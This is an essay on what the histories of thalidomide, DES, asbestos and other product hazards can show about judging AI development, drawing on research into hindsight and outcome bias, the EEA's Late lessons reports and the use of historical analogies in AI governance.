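# What past chemical and drug disasters can and cannot tell us about judging AI development

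## Hindsight, early warnings and the question of transfer to AI

During the twentieth century, companies sold drugs and chemicals that turned out to cause serious harm. Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, caused limb defects in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Leaded petrol, on sale from the 1920s, spread a nerve poison through city air. Asbestos, used to insulate ships and buildings, killed many of the people who worked with it. Doctors, scientists or factory inspectors warned about each of these products before sales stopped, and historians and regulators have since tried to work out why the warnings took so long to have an effect.

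Some people now also use these histories to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) developers and governments are ignoring warnings today, as past manufacturers and regulators ignored warnings about products that proved harmful, and that people should therefore judge AI development now as they judge the sale of those products in retrospect. Similar reasoning was applied earlier to other technologies. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), for example, argued that societies need to apply the lessons of older hazards, such as lead in petrol and the pesticide DDT, to nanotechnology and mobile phones.

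The part of the argument about the past is a hindsight-based critique, in which someone who knows the outcome judges that people should have acted earlier. One objection is that the old warnings look clearer to us than they did to the people who received them. Another is that authors chose the cases because they ended badly, and few people write histories of false alarms. A critic could also accept the histories entirely and reply that AI differs from lead or thalidomide in ways that matter.

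These objections are independent and need different evidence. None is enough by itself to defeat the critique. If the evidence decision-makers had at the time was already strong enough to justify action, the critique stands even though its author knows what happened later.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. The classic demonstration is the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal in 2003. Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how likely each of four possible outcomes was, with their answers adding up to 100%. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final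 sentence reporting one of the outcomes as fact. Each outcome went to a different group, so most of these reports were false.

Students who had no report put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students who believed a false report of a Gurkha victory gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had no report. Across six runs of the experiment, covering four events, a report raised the estimate for the reported outcome in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

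Trying to disregard the outcome made little difference. When Fischhoff told 80 new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average gap was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when another 94 students had to guess how people who did not know the outcome would answer, which is roughly the historian's task.

Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the passage had been. Students who believed the British had won rated the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as highly relevant, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it little weight. This may be the more troubling result for anyone studying early warnings (credible, evidence-based signals of possible harm that come before people generally accept that the harm is real), because knowing the ending affects which facts look like warnings. Fischhoff quotes the historian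 Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

Fischhoff calculated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its odds in the students' minds, so a critique made in hindsight can be discounted by halving the odds it implies. If a reader of an asbestos history concludes that the harm was 90% likely on the evidence of the day, halving the odds lowers that to about 82%, which would hardly change what a sensible regulator should have done. A reader who says 60% should come down to about 43%, and that correction could matter. This is only a rough guide, since the distortion was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and a real history leaves out far more than a 150-word passage does.

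FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT records the other two, by Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), as failures, and Seda and colleagues concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The size of the effect in this design is therefore uncertain.

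The wider evidence for hindsight bias does not depend on that design. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists earlier studies that found the bias in surgeons appraising cases, physicians assessing a diagnosis and voters recalling their election predictions. The paper's own experiment comes closest to the question of whether somebody should have heeded a warning.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates heard a half-hour recording, accompanied by slides, about a city deciding whether to employ an operator at its drawbridge through the winter. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. Employing the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worth its price if the chance of a flood exceeded 10% a year. This follows the Hand formula, a standard American legal test of negligence, under which a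 party is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, *P* × *L*. One group of students acted as a planning committee before the decision. The others acted as jurors after a flood, in a suit by a bakery whose property the water had damaged.

Everyone heard the same evidence, including an early warning. The city's disaster commission had written a memorandum recommending that the city consider hiring a winter operator. An engineer from the commission presented it, but the commission's chairman dismissed the engineer as overzealous. Of the students judging beforehand, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. Of those judging afterwards, 56.9% (29 of 51) found the city negligent for not hiring one. The judge had cautioned about half of these jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out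 differently. The caution had no detectable effect. Of the jurors who heard it, 56.0% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

This result does not show that the committee was right and the jurors wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Committee work and a trial are also somewhat different tasks, and the jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof. The case was also close, since the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years (about 8%), although never as high as the new bridge. Knowing the outcome can easily change the verdict in a case that close, but is less likely to when the evidence points strongly one way. This is a reason to examine each historical case separately before dismissing it as hindsight.

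### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Unlike hindsight bias, it can occur even when the judge has the probabilities right. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated it by telling participants the odds.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man of 55. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points. The participants Baron and Hershey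 asked generally agreed that outcomes should not affect such judgments, though outcomes did affect their own.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but this result has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) is a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version of a case and so could not copy an earlier answer. The effects ranged from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. They appeared even among people who had said outcomes should be irrelevant.

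However, a bad outcome is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey point out that this inference is reasonable when the people judging the decision don't know what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. This applies to a manufacturer with unpublished test results. Once the company's internal documents become public, this reason for relying on the outcome no longer holds, and the documents should be used to establish what the company knew.

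People can also legitimately use an outcome to learn about the probabilities in similar situations, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives information about the remaining cards. Whether the drug and chemical disasters can inform a judgement about AI depends on whether AI is similar enough to those cases.

### The *Late lessons* reports

The most systematic attempt to draw general lessons from such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes (2001 and 2013) by the European Environment Agency, a European Union body that supplies environmental information to policy-makers. The first volume covers 14 well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including asbestos, benzene and the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES). Its editors chose hazards whose effects were sufficiently understood to judge how well governments and others had dealt with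 them.

The editors set the authors four questions:

- When did the first credible scientific warning of potential harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, about it, and when?
- What costs and benefits followed, for which groups and over what period?
- What lessons might help future decisions?

The European Environment Agency also addressed hindsight in the introduction, writing that conclusions should rest on "the spirit of the times" and not on the luxury of hindsight. That is the right standard, but the experiments above suggest that merely instructing people to follow it will not help much. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people do somewhat better when they have to write down reasons why events might have gone another way. A historian could do something similar by listing, for each date, the other conclusions that the evidence then supported.

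Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, which is both a strength and a weakness. Joe Farman, who wrote on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had carried out the first cohort study of exposed workers. People like this know what was in the files and what colleagues believed at the time. But they had also often been on the side that was later proved right, and the editors drew readers' attention to their involvement for that reason.

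All 14 cases are false negatives, meaning real hazards that nobody acted on in time. The editors also looked for false positives, meaning supposed hazards that somebody acted on but that later proved not to exist. They invited industry representatives to submit examples, but judged that no suitable one emerged. According to a chapter on false positives added in the 2013 volume, they are rare compared with false negatives.

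For the 2013 volume, the editors chose topics with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Authors worked from seven questions, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. The introduction omits the advice about the spirit of the times and draws blunter conclusions. For nine health hazards, including leaded petrol and DDT, the editors found that there had been "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" and that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

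The European Environment Agency was more guarded in the conclusions of the first volume. It accepted that some of the costly consequences could not have been foreseen, while others followed warnings that people had clearly ignored. Criticizing decisions in hindsight is fair only in the second case, and telling the two cases apart requires knowing when the warnings were given.

### Recognition lag and response lag

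*Recognition lag* is the time between the first wide use of a product and general acceptance that it does harm. *Response lag* is the time between a credible warning and effective action on it. *Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm. Long latency tends to lengthen the recognition lag, because people cannot count injuries that have not yet appeared. It does not by itself explain a long response lag, which begins only once there is a credible warning.

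The length of the delay in responding to asbestos depends heavily on the choice of starting date. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp, glass-like particles were harmful when suspended in workroom air. The UK government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. The response lag is a hundred years if measured between those dates, as it is in the European Environment Agency's introduction.

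Deane was not warning about cancer, though. The agency's concluding table lists mesothelioma, the cancer of the lining of the lung that accounts for many of the later deaths, as something people did not know about before 1959. The ban came 39 years later. That end date is also debatable, because British regulations of 1931 already required dust control in asbestos factories, although they did not stop the deaths. Excluding later knowledge therefore removes more than half of the famous century of delay, but hindsight bias cannot explain the remaining 39 years.

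The 1854 cholera outbreak in London is the opposite extreme. The disease appeared within hours of exposure, and the physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died in one district over a few days had drunk from the same pump. On 7 September Snow recommended removing the pump's handle, and the authorities did so the next day. Five years earlier, he had published his theory that cholera spread through contaminated water, but most experts still believed it spread through the air. Removing the handle was cheap and easy to undo, so the authorities could act before settling the scientific question. This is an early example of what later became the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm.

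### The Collingridge dilemma

Most technologies become harder to change as people come to rely on them. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can alter or abandon it cheaply but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are apparent, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

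This problem is worst for chemicals whose harm appears long after exposure. In the preface to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency's executive director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, described "pipelines" of unstoppable harm from asbestos and from the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. Exposures that had already happened would go on causing disease for decades, whatever governments did next.

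Collingridge proposed favouring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping decisions about them open for as long as possible. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. On this view, a regulator in the early years of a product may deserve little blame for failing to predict a particular disease, but rather more for allowing an industry to grow in a way that made later correction so difficult. Two empirical questions remain for any new technology, which are how quickly its effects become visible and how quickly it becomes entrenched. The answers may differ between AI and asbestos, and between kinds of AI system.

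### When a lesson transfers

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to write down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before relying on it. For asbestos and AI, one similarity would be that private companies profit from a product while doing much of the safety testing themselves. One difference would be that asbestos remained the same mineral for a century, whereas developers replace their AI models every few months.

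Lists like these are a useful check on enthusiasm, but they don't show which entries matter. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to decide by distinguishing relations between the two cases in an analogy, such as a shared property, from relations within a single case, such as a causal link between two of its properties. An analogy has force when the shared properties are the ones that cause the outcome in question. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) develops a related view, that the person making the argument has to state the connection in the original case explicitly and give some reason to think it could hold in the new one.

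A lesson from past early warnings applies to a new case only if the cause behind it is present there too. The lesson of asbestos therefore depends on why the response took so long. If the main reason was that the cancers took decades to appear, the lesson is about slow diseases and has little bearing on an AI system whose failures show within days.

The *Late lessons* volumes also contain explanations more favourable to the argument under test. Jiménez Beltrán judged that a lack of political will had mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. Preventive action has immediate costs for identifiable parties, while the costs of inaction are usually spread out and come later. The European Environment Agency added that misplaced certainty that a product was harmless had played a key role in most of the delays.

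That explanation does not depend on chemistry. Somebody who believes that the old lessons apply to AI almost unchanged therefore needs to show only that AI companies and governments face similar incentives and respond to them in similar ways. Differences in the technology do not rebut that claim unless they change the incentives. The weak point is the causal claim, because the cases collected are almost all disasters, and we cannot tell from them whether companies behave any differently when a warning is false.

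### What else comparisons can do

Some uses of history do not require such a close match. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software with uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a single kind of physical device. Hatz replies that much of the literature was not written to find a policy to copy.

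Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters any state from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI. Others look for failures to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Old proposals can also make bold ideas respectable again, as when Emery-Xu and colleagues revived international control for AI.

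The drug and chemical cases can be used in all these ways. They supply concepts such as latency and response lag, and they show what has gone wrong before. But the argument that people should judge AI developers as they now judge the makers of leaded petrol is a verdict on particular people, so it requires the causes in the two cases to match. Even an argument that a past model would not work for AI requires some understanding of causes. Many of the works that Hatz reviewed doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee AI, partly because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. That reasoning presupposes some account of what makes nuclear inspection work.

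The choice of comparison can largely determine the conclusion. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that the suitable model depends on the kind of AI. For instance, a nuclear model might fit systems that pose serious risks, need large resources and depend on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, while the looser governance of the internet might fit low-risk systems. For systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer pointed to genetic engineering and advised caution about copying the governance of encryption. The most relevant comparison may also change over time. Early studies in Hatz's review mostly drew on the 1940s, when scientists were debating a bomb that did not yet exist, while more recent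 ones draw on the treaties and inspection regimes that came afterwards. Hatz suggests that the best analogy for AI may be changing faster than researchers can study it.

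## Thalidomide and DES, two drugs given in pregnancy

Doctors gave both thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women, and both drugs injured some of the children. The injuries from thalidomide were mostly visible at birth, while those from DES included a cancer that appeared when the daughters were about 19. Comparing the two drugs gives some idea of how much of the delay in such cases came from the time injuries took to appear and how much from other causes.

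### Thalidomide from 1954 to 1961

Two researchers at Chemie Grünenthal, a family-owned West German drug company, synthesised thalidomide in the spring of 1954. The company sold it from late 1956 in a cold remedy called Grippex, and from late 1957 as a sedative called Contergan, which West Germans could buy without a prescription. *Before thalidomide* (Frank, Groß and Biermanns, 2026) reports that the firm's head of research, Heinrich Mückter, received at least 1% of the profits from product sales, or more than 1.9 million marks between 1951 and 1961. Not all of this money came from thalidomide, since the company also sold penicillin, but Mückter was responsible for testing the drug and had a personal stake in its sales.

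The claim that thalidomide was safe rested largely on a 1956 paper by Mückter and two other researchers. Mice survived doses of more than 5,000 mg per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 mg/kg of phenobarbitone, a barbiturate sedative, killed half the mice given it. The three men concluded that thalidomide had extremely low toxicity. They had not measured how much of the drug reached the blood. According to Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, doing so would have shown that the mice were not absorbing it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, Grünenthal's British licensee, raised this possibility in print in 1960. Some months after his first experiments, Somers found that finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just begun selling a similar syrup for children.

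The first warnings concerned nerve damage in adults. From April 1959, pharmacists and doctors told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October a neurologist named Voss wrote to the company about three patients who had taken Contergan for a year and had polyneuritis, a disease of the nerves in the limbs. Grünenthal replied, falsely, that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

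Voss described the three cases at a congress in Düsseldorf in April 1960, and other doctors then came forward with more. One of them, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. Company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961, for reasons that remain unclear. A Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had already published four cases in the *British Medical Journal* on 31 December 1960. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to the drug, and Grünenthal took steps to restrict it to prescription.

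The evidence about birth defects came later and was harder to interpret. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) explains that thalidomide harms an embryo only if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after conception. Many women therefore took it during pregnancy and had healthy children. The best-known injury is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. Weidenbach, a Munich gynaecologist, described a case in 1959 and found no similar case in the German literature. In September 1960 two paediatricians presented the cases of two badly malformed babies born on consecutive days in the same small town.

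By early 1961 there was clearly an epidemic, but its cause was unknown. The Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked one parent whether the mother had taken any new drugs, and received a list of ten that did not include Contergan. In August another paediatrician, Weicker, had detailed histories of 20 cases, five of which mentioned Contergan. But he had been led to believe that thalidomide was also widely used in the United States, where doctors were not seeing an epidemic. It had never gone on sale there. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, recalled in a memoir published by the agency that a letter from the German firm gave the impression that it had. The only American centre that reported cases to Weicker was in Cincinnati, home of the company testing thalidomide in the United States, and he discounted its report.

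Five of the 20 mothers had taken thalidomide. At the time, this was weak evidence against a very popular sedative, because nobody had asked how many mothers of healthy babies had taken it too. Those five histories look conclusive now because we know that the drug caused the birth defects.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similar limb defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961. He had never seen such defects at that hospital before. Thalidomide was the only drug that appeared in all three mothers' notes. On 13 June McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it, and he told the Australian representatives of Distillers. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the expense. Distillers in London did not receive McBride's report until 21 November.

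By that time Lenz had reached the same conclusion. In November two more mothers told him that they had taken Contergan, and Weicker rechecked his collection of cases and found 34 with positive evidence of use. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal and then sent his reasons by registered express letter on 16 November. The company began withdrawing the drug within two weeks. The British withdrawal followed on 2 December, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on*. On 16 December *The Lancet* published a letter in which McBride put the rate of severe abnormalities at almost 20% among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% for congenital abnormalities in general.

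Some experts were still unconvinced. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on the causes of birth defects, pointed out that some mothers had taken thalidomide and had normal children, while others had affected children and said they had never taken it. The mothers with normal children had taken it outside the sensitive weeks of pregnancy, and some of the others had probably taken it unknowingly, in remedies that did not list it by name. Warkany later wrote that the real proof came when the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn.

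Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and Vargesson estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with injuries. Up to 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy. About 5,000 of the children were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. These figures leave out an unknown number of miscarriages and stillbirths.

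### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before women took it. The suppliers later argued that drug companies did not normally run such tests in the 1950s, and Grünenthal maintains that it followed the standards of the time.

Botting rejects this defence and cites meprobamate, a tranquilliser that the researcher Berger described in 1954. Berger fed it to male and female rats for 15 months at three doses, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the newborns, which were normal. He also tested it on dogs and monkeys and tracked what became of it in the body. This shows that a company could have tested thalidomide on breeding animals, but it is a single example, and the litters were a small part of a long study of general toxicity, so it does not show that most companies ran such tests.

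Later experiments suggest what such a test would have found. Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits as soon as he heard about the birth defects, and within five months he had published his finding that some young were born with shortened front legs. He used 150 mg/kg, but later got the same result with 30 mg/kg. Other researchers produced malformed rats before the end of 1962. More often, though, the rat embryos died and the mother's body reabsorbed them. About 20 papers in the two years after the withdrawal reported reabsorbed embryos and small litters. Mice were less sensitive.

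*Are animal models predictive for humans* concludes the opposite, that animal tests would not have prevented the disaster. It quotes a review by Schardein in which tests on about 10 strains of rat, 15 strains of mouse, 11 breeds of rabbit and many other species produced birth defects "only occasionally". Developmental Biology Online's *Thalidomide as a Teratogen* also states that pregnant mice and rats, the usual test animals, do not bear malformed pups when given the drug.

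Botting attributes many of the negative results to poor technique. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in all but acidic solutions, so some laboratories were probably giving their animals inactive breakdown products. Rats and mice usually give birth at night and eat deformed young, so a researcher who counts the litter in the morning can miss them. Skeletal defects in such small animals are also hard to see without a special stain. One team detected twice as many in rats when it used the stain.

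The dispute is also about animal testing more broadly. Botting was answering campaigners who used thalidomide as evidence against animal experiments, while the opposing paper argues that animals are generally poor predictors of human reactions. Their evidence on thalidomide itself is fairly compatible. If Grünenthal had fed the drug to breeding rats in 1956, as Berger did with meprobamate, it might well have seen small litters and few or no deformed pups. We do not know whether the company would have stopped because of small litters. Tests on rabbits would have had a better chance of revealing the limb defects.

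British guidelines of 1964 called for tests on rabbits as well as rats or mice, and for a count of reabsorbed embryos. Botting has no doubt that thalidomide would have failed these tests, and this seems right. But the guidelines were written after thalidomide's effects were known, so they don't show what tests a careful company would have thought to run in 1956.

Doctors were also quickly learning that drugs could harm fetuses and newborns. By 1960 they knew that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls, that one form of vitamin K could seriously harm newborns, and that very small babies could not break down the antibiotic chloramphenicol as adults do. A review article that year collected this evidence. Launching thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 without testing its effects in pregnancy is therefore easier to defend than still promoting it for morning sickness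 in 1961.

Vargesson concludes that it "remains unclear" whether the disaster could have been prevented, partly because people still dispute what tests Grünenthal carried out and when it learned that the drug harmed embryos. That is a reasonable conclusion about the birth defects, but Grünenthal's marketing can be criticized without hindsight. The company sold thalidomide as completely harmless without having measured its absorption, and advertisements still described it as safe after hundreds of patients had suffered nerve damage.

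### Frances Kelsey and the American application

The William S. Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States on 12 September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency on 1 August, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. American law required a company to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Approval was automatic after 60 days unless a reviewer wrote to the company before then and specified what was missing from the application.

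Kelsey and two colleagues found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well animals had absorbed the drug, the same weakness that Somers had noticed. Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence, which was about 30 doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe, though according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Kelsey did not necessarily think at this stage that it was unsafe.

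Kelsey's second objection concerned nerve damage. In early 1961 she read Florence's letter in the *British Medical Journal* and asked Merrell for more information. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, had evidently seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to him that the company appeared to have known about the nerve damage but not disclosed it forthrightly.

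The question about pregnancy arose because, if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might harm a fetus. Kelsey recalled that she and her colleagues were "not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily". Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, though it offered to put a warning on the label.

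In September 1961 Merrell brought its clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue for thalidomide's approval. The investigators criticised the agency until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and they realised there were no data. Murray replied that any problem would already have come to light because the drug was so widely used. This would have been a good argument if someone had been recording birth defects together with the drugs the mothers had taken. In Germany, Lenz and others were by then counting the cases without knowing their cause.

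On 30 November Murray told the FDA about the German withdrawal. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised by the news. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award for averting a disaster, but she did not need to foresee it to have good reason to wait. The evidence of safety was poor, nerve damage was a serious side effect for a sleeping pill, and nobody had studied the drug's effects during most of pregnancy. Waiting would have been reasonable even if thalidomide had later proved harmless to the fetus. It did have a drawback, since thalidomide was much safer than barbiturates in an overdose. Merrell argued this at the time, and Kelsey later saw some truth in it. But other sedatives were available, and the FDA was asking for evidence as modest as case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy.

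The outcome also involved luck. Merrell was willing to add warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy, and the FDA had accepted similar disclaimers for other drugs. Kelsey suspected that the application was so weak because Merrell had seen the drug succeed in Europe and expected no difficulty. With better clinical studies, the company might have won approval before anybody suspected birth defects. Warsh (2018), following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, argues that the story of a lone heroine also obscures the work of a team applying new professional standards. The team's work offers a more useful lesson, because an agency can adopt a standard of evidence more easily than it can find another reviewer like Kelsey.

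The review did not protect everyone. While it was under way, Merrell sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to an estimated 20,000 patients. The company told some of these doctors that they need not bother much with records. It warned only a limited number of them about the birth defects in December 1961 and wrote to the rest the following year. The FDA eventually linked ten American cases of phocomelia to the samples and at least seven to thalidomide obtained abroad. Congress closed this gap in 1962 with a law that gave the FDA oversight of drug testing on patients.

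### DES and the trial of 1953

The British chemist Charles Dodds synthesised DES in 1938. It was cheap and unpatented, and many companies made it. According to *Are the Effects of DES Over*, Dodds reported that it could prevent or end pregnancy in rats and rabbits and suggested that it might cause cancer. The FDA approved it in 1941 for conditions such as menopausal symptoms and in 1947 for preventing miscarriage, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018).

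The use of DES in pregnancy came from two Harvard researchers, George and Olive Smith. They believed that many pregnancies failed because the mother produced too little of certain hormones, and that DES would correct this. Women who took it in their studies had fewer miscarriages and premature births. However, *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* points out that the Smiths did not assign women to treatment at random, and that both doctors and patients knew who was receiving the drug. Companies recommended DES more widely than the Smiths did. One advertisement recommended it, combined with vitamins, "for routine prophylaxis in ALL pregnancies", while Olive Smith told colleagues in 1953 that she and her husband had never advised giving it to everyone.

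In *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value*, Dieckmann and colleagues (1953) reported a trial at the Chicago Lying-in Hospital. They gave DES to 840 pregnant women, on a schedule the Smiths had suggested, and an identical-looking placebo to 806 others. DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths around the time of birth or toxaemia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. When Dieckmann's team presented the results, Willard Allen of St Louis reported nearly the same findings from 350 of his patients. George Smith said that he and his wife wished they had given their own comparison group a placebo.

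Some doctors had a reason for discounting the trial. Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, notes that Dieckmann had tested DES on unselected, mostly healthy women, while the Smiths had treated women with previous miscarriages or bleeding. A drug might help the second group but not the first. The Chicago team had partly anticipated this objection by repeating its analysis with the groups adjusted to match the Smiths'. Its spokesman, Davis, conceded that the answer could be wrong, but he reasonably said that anyone who wanted to show a benefit would need at least as many patients, studied just as carefully. Even so, the National Academy of Sciences still rated DES "possibly effective" in the 1960s. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* attributes the neglect of the trial to the wide acceptance of the Smiths' hormonal theory.

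Warsh (2023) writes that DES began to lose favour among obstetricians once the trial was published. She cites a 1958 address in which E. D. Colvin of Emory University called the faith in hormones and vitamins against miscarriage unwarranted. The best figures on later use come from *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (Heinonen, 1972), which drew on market research. Its most likely estimate was that 10,000 to 16,000 girls born in the United States each year between 1960 and 1970 had been exposed, with an upper limit of 50,000. Counting boys too, the likely figure is 20,000 to 32,000 babies a year, or less than 1% of American births. Estimates for the whole period of DES use run from 2 million to nearly 5 million women, so use had probably fallen a long way by the 1960s. Herbst, however, describes use in that decade as still heavy.

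The 1953 data may even have contained a sign of harm. In *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the published figures and concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. They argued that a correct reading in 1953 could have prevented much of the later exposure. Hindsight bias is a concern, because DES was known to be dangerous by 1978 and they were looking for harm in data that Dieckmann's team had examined for benefit. But the reanalysis required only information that was available in 1953.

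### The cancer in the daughters

Until 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Over the next three years, doctors there treated seven young women for it. Most had clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a type that was rare even in older women. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during her pregnancy and wondered whether the drug could be connected to her daughter's cancer.

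In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. They studied eight patients aged 15 to 22, one of them from another hospital. They matched each patient with four women without the disease who had been born at the same hospital as her within five days of her birth, for 32 controls in all. They interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays and bleeding during the pregnancy, and about earlier miscarriages.

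Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the 32 control mothers. (UChicago Medicine's account says one control mother had taken it, but with either number, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.) Bleeding and earlier miscarriages, the reasons doctors prescribed DES, were also more common among the patients' mothers, so these complications could have caused the cancer instead. Herbst and colleagues thought DES was the more likely cause, partly because doctors had hardly ever seen the cancer in young women before the drug came into use. They called for more cases and animal experiments, but advised doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women without waiting for either.

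The paper appeared on 22 April 1971, and in November the FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy. Herbst set up a registry that had 91 cases by 1972 and eventually more than 700, about two-thirds of them with a history of exposure. Doctors in parts of Europe and elsewhere kept prescribing the drug after the FDA's warning.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted this cancer in 1947. It affected about one exposed daughter in 1,000, at an average age of 19. The 840 women who took DES in the Chicago trial would have had about 420 daughters, so the expected number of cases among them was 0.4. Even if Dieckmann's team had examined every child for 20 years, it would probably have found none. Doctors noticed the cancer only because it was almost unknown in young women. Exposed daughters also have a higher risk of breast cancer after 40, but because breast cancer is common, researchers did not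 establish the link until the 2000s.

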